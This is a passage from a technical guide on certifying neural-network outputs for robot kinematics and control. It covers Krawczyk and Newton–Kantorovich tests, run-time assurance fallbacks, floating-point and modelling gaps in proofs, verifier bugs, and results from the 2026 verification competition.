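For the two-link arm, suppose the network returns the angles (1°, 88°) for the target (1, 1), which the arm reaches exactly at (0°, 90°). Then A = 2.04 and B = 0.0352 rad, and C is at most 3 for this arm. The product 2 × 2 × 2.04 × 0.0352 × 3 is 0.86, so an exact pose exists with both angles within 0.070 rad (4.0°) of the network's. One Newton step reduces the errors in the two angles from 1° and 2° to about 0.01° and 0.02°.

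The test becomes stricter near singular positions, where A grows without limit. At the pose above, it allows a Newton step of up to 2.3°. With the elbow at 10°, the limit is only 0.3° to 0.4°, depending on the shoulder angle.

Krawczyk's method, which *Certifying zeros of polynomial systems using interval arithmetic* (2020) dates to 1969, uses interval arithmetic instead of the constant C. The program calculates with ranges instead of single numbers, and rounds each range outwards so that rounding errors cannot invalidate the result. It chooses a radius r and computes

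K = −Y·F(x₀) + (I − Y·J)·[−r, r],

where I is the identity matrix, Y is an approximate inverse of the Jacobian at x₀, and J is a range containing the Jacobian at every point within r of x₀. If K lies strictly inside [−r, r], exactly one solution lies within r of x₀. According to *Certified algebraic curve projections by path tracking* (2025), Krawczyk introduced the operator, Moore showed how to prove existence with it, and Rump added uniqueness.

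With x₀ = 1.225 and r = 0.05, the slope of x² ranges from 2.35 to 2.55, and K ranges from 0.0232 to 0.0273. The test succeeds, so the solution lies between 1.2482 and 1.2523, a much narrower interval than the one from the Newton–Kantorovich theorem.

*A posteriori validation of generalized polynomial chaos expansions* (2022) explains that theorems of this kind need a good approximate solution and a good approximate inverse of the derivative. The network supplies the approximate solution. If that solution is poor, the test fails, but it never certifies a solution that does not exist. A correct answer can also fail the test. *A priori bounds for certified Krawczyk homotopy tracking* (2025) points out that overly wide ranges can cause this even close to a true solution.

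Both tests need as many equations as unknowns. The hand pose of a seven-joint arm gives only six equations, so the engineer can fix one joint at the network's value and test the other six. The fuel gauge has more equations than unknowns, and its twelve noisy readings generally fit no state exactly, so the engineer needs an error bound that allows for noise.

### Certified kinematics in real time

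The controller of a Gough platform has to work out the plate's pose from the leg lengths at every update, typically every 1 to 5 milliseconds. Most controllers start Newton's method from the previous pose. Merlet considers this unsafe because the method may not converge, or may converge to a pose other than the nearest one.

Merlet's program instead uses the previous pose and the plate's maximum speed to find a small region that must contain the current pose, then searches that region for every solution. It uses interval arithmetic to discard boxes that cannot contain a solution and the Newton–Kantorovich test to identify boxes with exactly one, and it splits the rest. If two poses remain, the readings are not enough to determine which is correct, and the robot must stop immediately. Without a previous pose, finding every possible pose takes 10 to 30 seconds. Searching the small region is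 slower than using Newton's method alone but fast enough for the controller.

The speed depends heavily on how the engineer writes the equations. Merlet describes the plate by the nine coordinates of three of its attachment points instead of by a position and three angles. Each variable then appears only once in an equation, which keeps the ranges narrow. The second derivatives are also constant, which makes C easy to calculate.

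Robots that hang a platform from cables need a further check because a cable can go slack. Each set of taut cables has its own equations, so the same cable lengths can fit several poses. *On the real-time calculation of the forward kinematics* (Merlet, 2015) examines an eight-cable robot moving around a horizontal circle. At some points, up to four sets of taut cables were possible. A program that checks only the lengths could therefore accept the wrong state. It must also confirm that every taut cable has positive tension and that every slack cable is longer than the distance it spans. Several states may still remain, and Merlet needs a model of how the winches wind the cables to identify the one the robot reaches.

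### When checking is expensive

For physical fields, a check can take much longer than running the network. *Verifying the Outputs of PDE Solvers* (Dovelos, 2026) studies networks that predict the electric field around a heart-treatment electrode. These are forward models, but the check also tests each answer against the equations. The network returns a voltage field and a current field. If the voltages match their prescribed boundary values and the current conserves charge exactly, the energies of the two fields give a lower and an upper bound on the electrical impedance.

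With small networks that combine precomputed field patterns, the bounds were at most 0.0021% apart inside the training range. Outside it, they were 0.3% to 25% apart but still contained the true value every time. Conformal intervals, calibrated on old data to contain the true value 90% of the time, did so in 17 of 18 tests inside the range and in none of the 14 outside it. The check therefore detected a loss of accuracy that the conformal intervals missed.

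A prediction took about a millisecond and its check about a second. With a larger network, the prediction and check together took about 1.4 seconds. A conventional solver and the same check together took 1.8 seconds and gave bounds 200,000 to 300,000 times tighter, so there is little reason to use the larger network on this problem.

The network must also be accurate in the quantity the check measures. An earlier version of the larger network had a median voltage error of only 0.36 mV on a 1 V field, but its bounds were more than a thousand times wider than the impedance. Some grid cells were a nanometre thick, so small voltage differences across them implied very large fields. Dovelos brought the width of the bounds below 1% by changing the output grid, training on energy errors and enlarging the network.

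Someone other than the network's designer can do the check. *A posteriori certification of PDE approximations with particular application to neural networks* (2025) gives upper and lower error bounds for any approximate solution of such equations, including one from commercial software.

### What to do with a rejected answer

The least demanding response to a failed check is to try again. *PolicyIK* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a network for inverse kinematics. In simulation, the network's first attempt met a strict accuracy limit on 93.5% of tasks. Retries with adjusted goals raised this to 98.9%, with an average of 0.21 extra attempts per task. A forward pass takes 0.035 milliseconds and the controller updates every 33 milliseconds, so the network's computing time is negligible. Three conventional controllers scored 37 to 43 percentage points below the network's first attempt,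 so switching to one of them would not necessarily solve the remaining 1.1% of tasks.

An iterative solver can also start from an approximate answer. Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) do this for a seven-joint humanoid arm in *Real-Time Conformal-Seeded Hybrid Inverse Kinematics for Offset Redundant Manipulators*. A formula for a simplified arm gives candidate poses that miss by about 1 cm. A small learned model ranks them by how difficult they will be to refine, and a solver refines the top-ranked one with the arm's full geometry. The program accepts the result only if it is within 1 mm and 0.001 rad of the target and respects the joint limits. Otherwise it tries the next candidate, and it reports failure after a fixed number of attempts.

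With a fine enough set of candidates, this procedure solved all 2.5 million reachable test targets, in about 40 microseconds each. The same type of solver succeeded on only 65% when it started from random poses. The procedure ranks candidates using conformal bounds, but choosing the lowest of many bounds breaks exchangeability. The bounds' guarantee therefore does not apply to the chosen candidate, and the reason to trust the answer is the final check.

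A series of answers can produce a jerky motion even if each answer is accepted. When Vu and colleagues solved every point of a straight path from scratch, the program sometimes switched between poses, and the joints jumped by up to 0.045 rad in one cycle. Starting the solver from the previous pose avoids these jumps.

Solvers can also fail. For robots with sagging cables, *Mixing neural networks and the Newton method* reports that networks alone gave very approximate results, which Newton's method then made exact. The combination never failed in extensive tests, but there is no proof that it always works. Checking guarantees the answers it accepts, but it doesn't guarantee that the system will find an acceptable answer in time.

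The engineer therefore needs a fallback with a known running time. A program can prepare the fallback command first and replace it only if the network's answer passes the check before the deadline. The fallback may run often. If 99.9% of the network's answers pass and the controller updates 1,000 times a second, the fallback takes over about once a second.

*A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2026) distinguishes fallbacks that only prevent harm from those that can also finish the mission. A satellite can enter a safe mode, in which it turns its solar panels to the Sun and contacts the ground, or switch to a simpler trusted controller. Stopping the one-joint arm safely requires a brake or a controller that can hold it, because cutting the motor torque while the arm is horizontal makes it accelerate downward at 9.81 rad/s².

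A neural network can serve as the fallback if it is small enough to verify. In *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, Mandal, Amir and colleagues worked on the same kind of spacecraft docking problem that the ARCH tools failed on. They shrank the network's two hidden layers from 256 to 20 neurons each, replaced its smooth activation functions with ReLUs, and cut the maximum starting distance from 150 metres to 5. They could then prove that the spacecraft eventually docks. Such a fallback would be valid only within those 5 metres.

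### Run-time assurance

Some commands have no correct value to check against. Run-time assurance instead checks whether a command is safe and overrides it if it is not. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes an F-16 student pilot who passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g in May 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then levelled the wings and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

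The system did not need to predict what the pilot would do, and the same principle applies when a network is the main controller. If the override always works, safety does not depend on the network, so the engineer can retrain it without repeating the safety proof. Hobbs and colleagues still advise against relying on the override without some confidence in the main controller.

The override must act while the fallback can still succeed, just as the one-joint arm must start braking before it is too close to its stop. The program can check whether the fallback would still work by using a set of safe states that the engineer calculated in advance, or by simulating the fallback at each update.

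The oldest design is the Simplex architecture, which *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) summarizes as an unverified controller, a certified fallback and a switch between them. A safety filter instead changes the command only as much as necessary. The table compares the two for the one-joint arm moving at 2 rad/s towards a stop, when the network's command is to brake at 6 rad/s². The filter uses the earlier barrier condition, and the switch uses the earlier rule for a controller that updates every 0.01 seconds.

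| Distance to the stop | Braking with the filter | Braking with the switch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 rad | 6 rad/s² | 6 rad/s² |
| 0.20 rad | 10 rad/s² | 6 rad/s² |
| 0.15 rad | 15 rad/s² | 6 rad/s² |
| 0.12 rad | 18 rad/s² | 20 rad/s² |

The filter intervenes earlier and more smoothly. The switch leaves the network alone for longer and then brakes at full strength.

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports flight tests, on a modified F-16 in September 2024, of a filter that blended the pilot's commands with those of a backup controller. The filter passed all 14 test points, including some in which the pilot deliberately pushed against the safety limits. It was correcting a human pilot, so the tests do not show how often a filter would have to correct a neural network.

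A filter also needs an estimate of the state, which may come from an inverse model. If a run-time check shows that the arm's estimated angle is within 0.02 rad of the true one, the filter can subtract 0.02 rad from the distance to the stop. At an estimated 0.20 rad, it then requires braking at 12 rad/s² instead of 10. Without such a bound, the filter may fail together with the network. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that a filter can make the same mistake as the planner if both use the same corrupted camera images. It adds that engineers must separately show that the filter has the authority to intervene and can respond before the hazard causes harm.

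A system can avoid collisions without doing its job, so *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) also checks whether a command still allows a car to reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget.

The fallback's guarantee also depends on the plant model. The switch in the table is based on the arm braking at 20 rad/s² and takes over at about 0.125 rad. If a worn brake delivers only 15 rad/s², the arm needs 0.133 rad to halt from 2 rad/s and hits the stop. Hobbs and colleagues recommend a model that includes such uncertainty. For the arm, the engineer would calculate the switching distance from the weakest braking they can guarantee.

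## Find the gaps between the proof and the real system

A machine can be unsafe even when the proof is correct, because the machine may differ from the model. A worn brake is one such difference, and others come from the sensors, the computer's arithmetic and the verifier's code. A study of a small racing car shows how much such a difference can matter.

### A verified car on a real track

In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020) trained neural networks to steer a one-tenth-scale F1/10 race car along a hallway with right-angle turns. The networks' only input was a LiDAR scan, a set of distances that a laser measures in different directions. The car ran at constant throttle, with a top speed of about 2.4 m/s.

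The property to verify was that the car, starting anywhere in a 20 cm range, never comes within 0.3 m of a wall during a seven-second run with one turn. The verifier, Verisig, could not handle all 1,081 rays of a full LiDAR scan, so most of the networks used 21. Verisig had to split the starting range into pieces 0.2 or 0.5 cm wide, and each piece took between 1 and 6.5 hours on average. About a tenth of that time went into the network, and the rest went into the car's motion and the LiDAR model. Verisig verified ten of the twelve 21-ray controllers.

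Ivanov and colleagues then tested each controller ten times in a real hallway of the same dimensions. With most reflective surfaces covered, the ten verified controllers avoided the walls in 90 of 100 runs. With the surfaces uncovered, they avoided the walls in only 64, and one crashed every time.

The crashes happened because the LiDAR model left out reflections. When a surface reflects a ray away, the scan shows no obstacle in that direction. The model predicted more than 90% of the other rays to within 5 cm. Ivanov and colleagues reproduced the crashes in simulation by removing five rays near the turn, and four verified controllers then stayed safe in 24% to 83% of runs. If the model had included missing rays, no verifier could have proved those controllers safe, because they can crash when rays are missing. The algorithms the team used also failed to train a network that could withstand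 them.

The two controllers that Verisig could not verify avoided the walls in 19 of 20 runs with the surfaces covered and 8 of 20 with them uncovered. In the covered hallway they did no worse than the verified controllers, though 20 runs is a small sample. The width of the pieces may be more informative, because a network that needs narrow pieces is sensitive to small changes in its input. With the surfaces uncovered, the seven verified controllers that needed only 0.5 cm pieces were safe in 52 of 70 runs, compared with 12 of 30 for the three that needed 0.2 cm pieces. The training algorithm may explain part of this difference, since six of the seven were trained with the same algorithm and none of the three used it.

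### Put the uncertainty into the model

An engineer can replace an uncertain parameter in the plant model with a range and prove the error bound for every value in that range. Suppose the one-joint arm may carry up to 0.2 kg extra, and its friction coefficient may be anywhere from 0 to 0.2 instead of exactly 0.1. Within the verified domain, the torque it needs can differ from the original equation by up to 1 N·m for inertia, 1.96 N·m for gravity and 0.2 N·m for friction. A network within 0.5 N·m of the original equation can therefore be wrong by up to 3.66 N·m.

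Dividing that torque error by the loaded arm's inertia of 1.2 kg·m² gives an acceleration error of 3.05 rad/s². With feedback gains of 100 and 20, the bound on the tracking error grows from 0.29° to 1.7°. Even by the sharper calculation, feedback now needs 3.9 of the 5 rad/s² in the verified domain, which leaves 1.1 rad/s² for the planned motion.

Training the network for a load of 0.1 kg would halve the part of the error that comes from the load. It is better to measure the load and give it to the network as an input. If the measurement is accurate to 0.02 kg and the network is still within 0.5 N·m of the correct torque for that input, the bound falls to 1.0 N·m. For parts that wear, the range has to cover the values just before the next service as well as those the engineer measured when the arm was new.

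*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) applies the same idea to a whole closed loop. A disturbance in the plant's equations can take any value in a set at any moment, and the controller receives the true state plus an error from a second set. A network verifier bounds every command the network could give under those errors. The analysis then works backwards from the unsafe states to find every starting state from which the worst combination of disturbances and errors could cause a failure. From all other states, the system stays safe at every moment up to a time limit.

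They point out that an engineer can always choose an error set large enough to contain every sensor error, but this makes the result more pessimistic. For the racing car, it would be much more pessimistic. If a ray can read 5 m when the wall is 1 m away, the set has to include a 4 m error, and few controllers would pass.

### Detect inputs that the proof excludes

The simplest run-time check compares each input with the limits of the verified domain. It catches a commanded acceleration of 7 rad/s² when the proof only covers values up to 5 rad/s², but it misses a reflected LiDAR ray, which reads 5 m, the same as when no wall is in range.

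A stronger check uses the forward model to compare the readings with each other. In the beacon room, it rejects the impossible pair (2, 2). In a straight hallway, a ray that reads 5 m between two neighbours that read 1.2 m has probably missed the wall. But near a turn, a real opening can produce the same jump.

This kind of check needs more readings than unknowns. The fuel gauge has twelve readings for four unknowns, so a stuck pressure sensor's reading will usually be inconsistent with the others. Two beacons give only two readings for two coordinates, so a slightly wrong pair usually fits some other position in the room, and the check misses it.

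The tracking bound can also serve as an alarm. According to the original proof, the arm's angle never differs from the plan by more than 0.005 rad. If the arm picks up 0.2 kg and holds it out horizontally, it sags by about 0.02 rad, which exceeds the bound. The controller can then detect that some assumption has failed, though not which one, and switch to its fallback. None of these checks detects a change in how often different motions occur, which would invalidate a statistical bound.

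### Proofs in discrete time

Some closed-loop proofs, including CLIPPER's, use Euler steps, which assume that every rate stays constant during a step. Such a proof does not automatically hold in continuous time. Akinwande and colleagues caution that a tool's performance in continuous time does not automatically carry over to discrete time.

Suppose the one-joint arm starts at rest and accelerates at 5 rad/s². With steps of 0.1 seconds, Euler's method predicts that it moves 0.3 rad in 0.4 seconds, but it actually moves 0.4 rad. A proof that the Euler model stays clear of a stop at 0.35 rad would be correct, but the real arm would hit the stop.

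The engineer can close this gap by adding the error of each step to the model. The angle at the end of a step differs from Euler's prediction by at most half the largest acceleration times the square of the step length, here 0.025 rad. Over four steps this adds up to 0.1 rad, so the enclosure reaches 0.4 rad and the proof rightly fails. The step formula in CLIPPER already has a disturbance term that could hold this error. Velocity needs its own error term if the acceleration can change during a step.

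Shortening the steps to 0.01 seconds reduces the total from 0.1 to 0.01 rad, but the verifier then has to follow ten times as many steps. The proof also covers only the ends of the steps. To cover the time between them, the engineer can widen each enclosure by the farthest the arm can travel within a step, or use a tool that works in continuous time, such as CORA.

### Rounding in the controller

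Most verifiers treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but a controller usually computes in floating point, where a 32-bit number keeps only about seven decimal digits. That is normally plenty for a torque, but rounding can cause larger errors when large numbers cancel. Suppose one layer of a network adds 10,000,000 to the torque and the next subtracts it. In exact arithmetic, the torque stays the same. A 32-bit number of that size has no digits left for fractions, so a torque of 7.4 N·m becomes 7 N·m. The error can reach 0.5 N·m, which is the whole error limit in the proof.

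Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, did something similar to an image classifier, adding a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and making the output layer cancel the addition. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. A formally verified program that uses exact arithmetic still certified 9,549 of 10,000 images as robust, meaning that no change within a set size alters their class. For 24 of those images, Murray found a change within that size that altered the class. Two other networks had 204 and 370 such failures.

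Without the added constants, the search found no failures at the standard size of change. It found them only for changes of at most about two millionths, starting from specially constructed images. So for a network with ordinary weights, rounding is a small risk unless the proven bound is right at the limit. The risk is larger if the weights come from someone the engineer doesn't trust.

Murray handles this by proving a separate bound on the difference between the rounded and exact outputs for every input in the set. The engineer then adds this bound to the error bound for the exact network. The method requires activation functions that floating point computes without rounding, such as ReLU, so it doesn't apply to the 12·tanh(z) output layer.

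Another approach is to verify the network's program code, including the arithmetic it actually uses. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports results for eight general software verifiers on 912 cases. None correctly proved more than 76 properties, and six gave some wrong answers.

### Rounding in the verifier

A verifier also rounds its own calculations, so it may "prove" a false claim even about the exact network. Jia and Rinard showed this for two verifiers (*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, 2020). In July 2026, Tsao and Talbot found the same problem in leading tools (*Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*).

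One test used nine cases from a benchmark with known answers, with the searches for counterexamples that most tools run first switched off. α,β-CROWN wrongly returned "verified" for two cases on an ordinary processor and for one of them on a GPU. PyRAT, which came third in the 2026 competition, was wrong on two cases on a GPU. The benchmark is unusually hard because its counterexamples lie exactly on the limit, where the smallest error can hide them. With its search switched on, α,β-CROWN had made no mistakes on this benchmark in the 2025 competition.

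Mixed-integer solvers also make rounding errors. Tsao and Talbot gave the solver Gurobi six equations in sines and cosines, and three of the six angles in its answer lay outside intervals guaranteed to contain a true solution. They were off by less than 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ radians, too little to affect any robot arm, but such an answer is an approximation and not a proof.

Interval arithmetic avoids the problem because it rounds every range outwards. PyRAT does this on an ordinary processor, where it solved only one of the nine cases within five minutes. Its GPU version uses the PyTorch library, which gives no control over the rounding direction. Tsao and Talbot's own program, JET, rounds safely on a GPU and made no mistakes, but solved only two cases.

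### Changes after verification

Engineers often quantize a network, storing its numbers with fewer bits, before deployment. Suppose the controller stores torques between −20 and 20 N·m as 8-bit integers. The 256 possible values are 0.157 N·m apart, so rounding the output alone adds an error of up to 0.078 N·m. A proven bound of 0.45 N·m becomes 0.53, which exceeds the limit of 0.5. With 16 bits, the added error is only 0.0003 N·m. Rounding the weights adds more error, and the amount depends on the network.

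The safest course is to verify the quantized network itself. The engineer can also treat the original network as the reference and prove that the quantized one agrees with it. Converting a network to another file format requires the same care. Running both versions on many inputs, including the worst points the verifier found, will catch gross mistakes such as a missing scale factor, but it doesn't prove that the two versions agree on every input.

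The same file can also give different results on different machines, because in floating point the order of operations can change the result. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give the example 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³, which equals 0 in 64-bit arithmetic if the computer works from left to right, but 1 if it subtracts first. They built networks that use such differences to detect where they are running and change their behaviour, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable. According to *TAO* (2025), the order can change when software merges operations or schedules them differently.

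The competition organizers had the same problem in 2025, when Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. For 2026, Ladner and colleagues used a single software version and ran every check on a CPU. That makes the results reproducible, but a counterexample very close to the limit may still fail on another computer. An engineer can likewise keep the software and hardware fixed, and make the rounding bound cover every order of summation.

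### Wrong answers from verifiers

Verifiers can also contain programming mistakes. In the main part of the 2026 competition, which had 3,373 cases, eight of the thirteen tools gave a wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample at least once. The winner, α,β-CROWN, had one such result, nnenum had 58 and NeuralSAT had 94. A new tool, Agate, had 955, which its developer attributes partly to a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. Vibecheck, which came second, had none, although its developers used an AI coding agent to write it in two months.

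These figures include both false proofs and invalid counterexamples, which are easier to detect. They may also leave out some false proofs, because when the right answer isn't known in advance, the organizers notice a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample.

To expose such errors, *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) provides 26 networks trained to contain 206 counterexamples that the usual searches do not find. A verifier must be wrong if it reports a property as proved when one of these counterexamples violates it. The benchmark revealed bugs in α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Marabou, another widely used verifier.

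### Proofs that another program can check

Proving a whole verifier correct would be close to infeasible, according to *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025), because mature verifiers are large and complex. Instead, the verifier can output its proof for a much smaller program to check. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes the usual proof as a tree that records how the verifier split the problem. Each final branch has a list of multipliers that combine its constraints into a contradiction.

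The x² example shows how this works. For x between 1 and 1.5, the ReLU is off and the error is x − 0.6 − 0.4y. Suppose the error could reach 0.05. Two inequalities would then hold:

x − 0.6 − 0.4y ≥ 0.05

y ≥ 2.5x − 1.5625

Multiplying the first by 1 and the second by 0.4, then adding them, cancels x and y and leaves −0.6 ≥ −0.575. This is false, so the error stays below 0.05 on this branch. The verifier had to find the multipliers 1 and 0.4, but the checker only has to multiply and add. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes writing the multipliers as fractions, so that the checker can calculate exactly and rounding in the verifier no longer matters.

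Marabou can produce such proofs for several piecewise-linear activation functions, but its original checker is part of Marabou itself (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025, *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*). Researchers have since written a separate checker and proved it correct.

Many fast verifiers first simplify the network, and this kind of proof does not cover that step. Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, propose a proof in two parts. One part shows that the simplified network has the property, and the other shows that its possible outputs include all those of the original. Their implementation, which combines Marabou with CORA, is still in progress. The competition does not yet require proofs, though Ladner and colleagues call this a long-term goal.

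For an inverse model, the checker must also confirm the bounds on the forward model. In the example, it must verify that the line 2.5x − 1.5625 never rises above x². This is easy to check because x² minus the line equals (x − 1.25)², which is never negative.

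## Compare what can be verified with what is deployed

The largest network in the 2026 verification competition was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, with a time limit that averaged 20 minutes per property on one machine. The fuel-gauge network is about 40,000 times smaller, yet Sidrane and colleagues needed 225 core-hours to verify it. Four years of software improvements and the use of graphics processors explain part of the difference, and the rest comes from what the two proofs cover.

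### Why the cost grows

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether some input in a given set makes a ReLU network violate a property. A proposed counterexample is quick to check, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. Such a method would also solve every other NP-complete problem quickly.

The proof works by turning logic puzzles into networks, and Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark that does the same. Each puzzle is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. The network has one input per variable, where 1 means true and 0 means false. The example clause fails only when a = 0, b = 0 and c = 1, and

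ReLU(c − a − b)

equals 1 in that case and 0 for every other combination of zeros and ones. Let the network's first output be 1 minus the sum of these terms over all clauses. It reaches 1 only if every clause holds.

The inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, and setting every variable to 0.5 would satisfy the example clause without answering the puzzle. A second output therefore adds up

ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1)

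over all variables x. Each term is zero at 0 and at 1 and positive in between. The puzzle has a solution exactly when some input makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0. With v variables and c clauses, this takes only c + 2v ReLUs in a single hidden layer.

Four tools solved all 100 cases in the benchmark, whose puzzles have up to 100 variables and therefore up to about 10³⁰ possible assignments. NP-completeness concerns the worst case and does not predict how long a particular network will take to verify.

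Verification time also grows exponentially with the number of inputs when the verifier splits their ranges. A torque network for a six-joint arm has 18 inputs, so dividing each range into ten gives 10¹⁸ boxes, which would take about 32,000 years to check at a million boxes per second. A good verifier needs far fewer boxes than a full grid, but the stability proof for the six-variable planar drone still required 1.1 billion subproblems.

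### Parameters, inputs, physics and time

Parameter count, the figure people usually quote, is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. One benchmark in the 2026 competition contains networks with two inputs and between 17,000 and 67 million parameters, many of them zero. α,β-CROWN solved all 32 cases. Another benchmark, on the stability of a drone controller, has six inputs and, by the organizers' count, 275 parameters. Only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck could prove any of its properties. PyRAT, which came third overall, found eight counterexamples but no proofs.

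The number of ReLUs that can switch on or off within the input set matters more. A benchmark called Relusplitter rewrites networks so that more of their ReLUs can switch, without changing their outputs. The two leading tools solved all 120 of its cases, but PyRAT solved 94.

The number of inputs, together with how far each can vary, is a better guide. Six benchmarks in the main track use networks with at most six inputs, and α,β-CROWN solved 390 of their 391 cases. In the whole track, 207 of the 209 cases it failed to solve involve images.

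The better verification tools outperform the others mostly on problems with nonlinear physics. In the power-grid benchmark, which has such physics, α,β-CROWN solved 68 of 69 cases, NeuralSAT 48 and PyRAT 40. All three solved every case in Collins Aerospace's aircraft-maintenance benchmark, whose networks have more inputs but contain only ReLUs and linear layers.

Verification is harder over many control steps because enclosures can grow from one step to the next, as they did for the docking spacecraft in the ARCH competition. An error bound for an inverse model covers a single step, so the engineer can account for the time horizon in the tracking calculation instead. This is a strong practical reason to prove an error bound whenever there is a correct answer to compare the model's output with.

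### What the competition results measure

In 2025, α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 cases on 16 main-track benchmarks, ahead of NeuralSAT with 2,437, according to Kaulen and colleagues. The 2026 main track had 24 benchmarks, and α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of 3,373 cases (94%), ahead of Vibecheck with 3,108. Almost a third of the 2026 cases came from one benchmark, but α,β-CROWN's share is still 93% if every benchmark counts equally. It also solved all 245 cases in the extended track. VGG16 was the largest network in both years.

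Verifying some networks has become much faster. The ACAS Xu networks for aircraft collision avoidance each have five inputs, 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters. When researchers first tried to verify them, the proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026 three tools solved all 186 cases with a limit of 116 seconds per case, and α,β-CROWN needed about two seconds for many of them.

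However, 94% is not the chance that a verifier will solve an engineer's new problem, because the people who propose a benchmark choose its input ranges and time limits, often to make the cases hard but feasible. Teams can also tune their tools to the benchmarks. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool, solved 1,551 cases (46%) by running a gradient search and then bound propagation without splitting, so nearly half of the cases didn't require the methods that make the leading tools strong.

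Other benchmarks include properties that current verifiers fail to decide. For one of them, Kaulen trained six image classifiers with recent methods that aim to make networks easy to verify. α,β-CROWN left 2,994 of 60,000 robustness properties undecided after 1,000 seconds each, including 14% of the properties for one network. The competition used 60 of the 60,000 properties, chosen to include many hard ones, and the best tool solved 38.

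Small vision transformers, with about 70,000 parameters, were also difficult to verify. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 properties. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200, but it finished tenth overall and gave ten wrong or unsupported answers on other benchmarks. The designers had removed most cases with counterexamples, so this benchmark would rarely expose a false proof. ACT's result therefore needs confirmation from another tool.

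### One picture and a whole domain

Each VGG16 property concerns one photograph. Some properties allow a single pixel to change and others allow small changes to all 150,528 input values, and the verifier proves that the classification stays the same. Near a single photograph, most ReLUs can't switch, so the network is almost linear and its 138 million parameters add little difficulty. An inverse model has to be verified over its whole domain, and a large share of its ReLUs will switch somewhere in that domain.

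The neighbourhoods in such proofs can be very small. A benchmark called MetaRoom tests whether a robot's object classifier gives the same answer when its camera moves by on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees. α,β-CROWN solved 99 of 100 cases. At that scale, covering one metre of camera travel in one direction would take 50,000 proofs.

Covering a domain this way is infeasible with more inputs. Suppose someone proves a property of the six-joint torque network around one motion, letting each input vary by ±1% of its largest value. Covering the whole domain with regions of this size would take 100 per axis, or 10³⁶ in total.

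Grese and Pasareanu, in *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, describe a way to verify more of the input space. An algorithm groups the data into clusters that share a label, and a verifier then finds how far from each cluster's centre the label provably stays the same. The resulting safe regions are usually larger than the neighbourhoods of individual points, and a controller can check at run time whether an input lies in one.

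This depends on the correct answer being constant within a region. An inverse model's correct answer changes from point to point, so the engineer needs a reference that changes with it. The taxiing-aircraft benchmark described earlier uses a separate linear model for each region as its reference. Its networks have about 203,000 parameters but only four inputs, and nine tools solved all 60 cases in 2026. The proofs for the separate regions together apply to the whole domain if the regions cover it.

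The competition also has a benchmark whose properties hold over a whole bounded state space. It contains networks that certify the safety of control systems with two to six state variables, together with the systems' dynamics. The networks have 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, about as many as the fuel gauge network. Three tools solved all 12 cases.

### Where inverse models fall on this scale

The torque network in the table is an example with two hidden layers of 128 ReLUs. The other rows describe networks that researchers have verified and give the best credible result for each.

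| Network | Parameters | Inputs | What the proofs cover | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | Whole state space | 12 of 12 solved |
| Fuel gauge | 3,321 | 12 readings from 4 unknowns | Whole domain, noise within 3 standard deviations | Error of at most about 15% |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Parts of the state space | 186 of 186 solved |
| Six-joint torque network | 19,718 | 18 | – | – |
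| Remaining life of an aircraft component | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | Mostly neighbourhoods of single points | 62 of 62 solved |
| Distance to a vehicle, with image generator | 500,000–68 million | 5 | Small ranges of distance and scene | 20 of 21 solved |
| VGG16 | 138 million | 150,528 | Neighbourhoods of single pictures | 18 of 18 solved |

The example torque network has only 1.5 times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network, so its size is no obstacle. The difficulty comes from its 18 inputs and the arm's equations, which multiply sines and cosines of several angles by velocities and accelerations. A proof for one or two joints, with three or six inputs, looks feasible with current tools, but a tight bound for all six joints over their full range probably is not, unless the engineer breaks the problem into parts.

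Networks that model inverse dynamics can often be made small enough to verify. If friction is the only unknown in a six-joint robot's dynamics, and each joint's friction depends only on that joint's velocity, six small networks can each learn the friction of one joint. A network with one input and 32 ReLUs has 97 parameters. Dividing each joint's velocity range into 400 cells gives only 2,400 cells to check in total.

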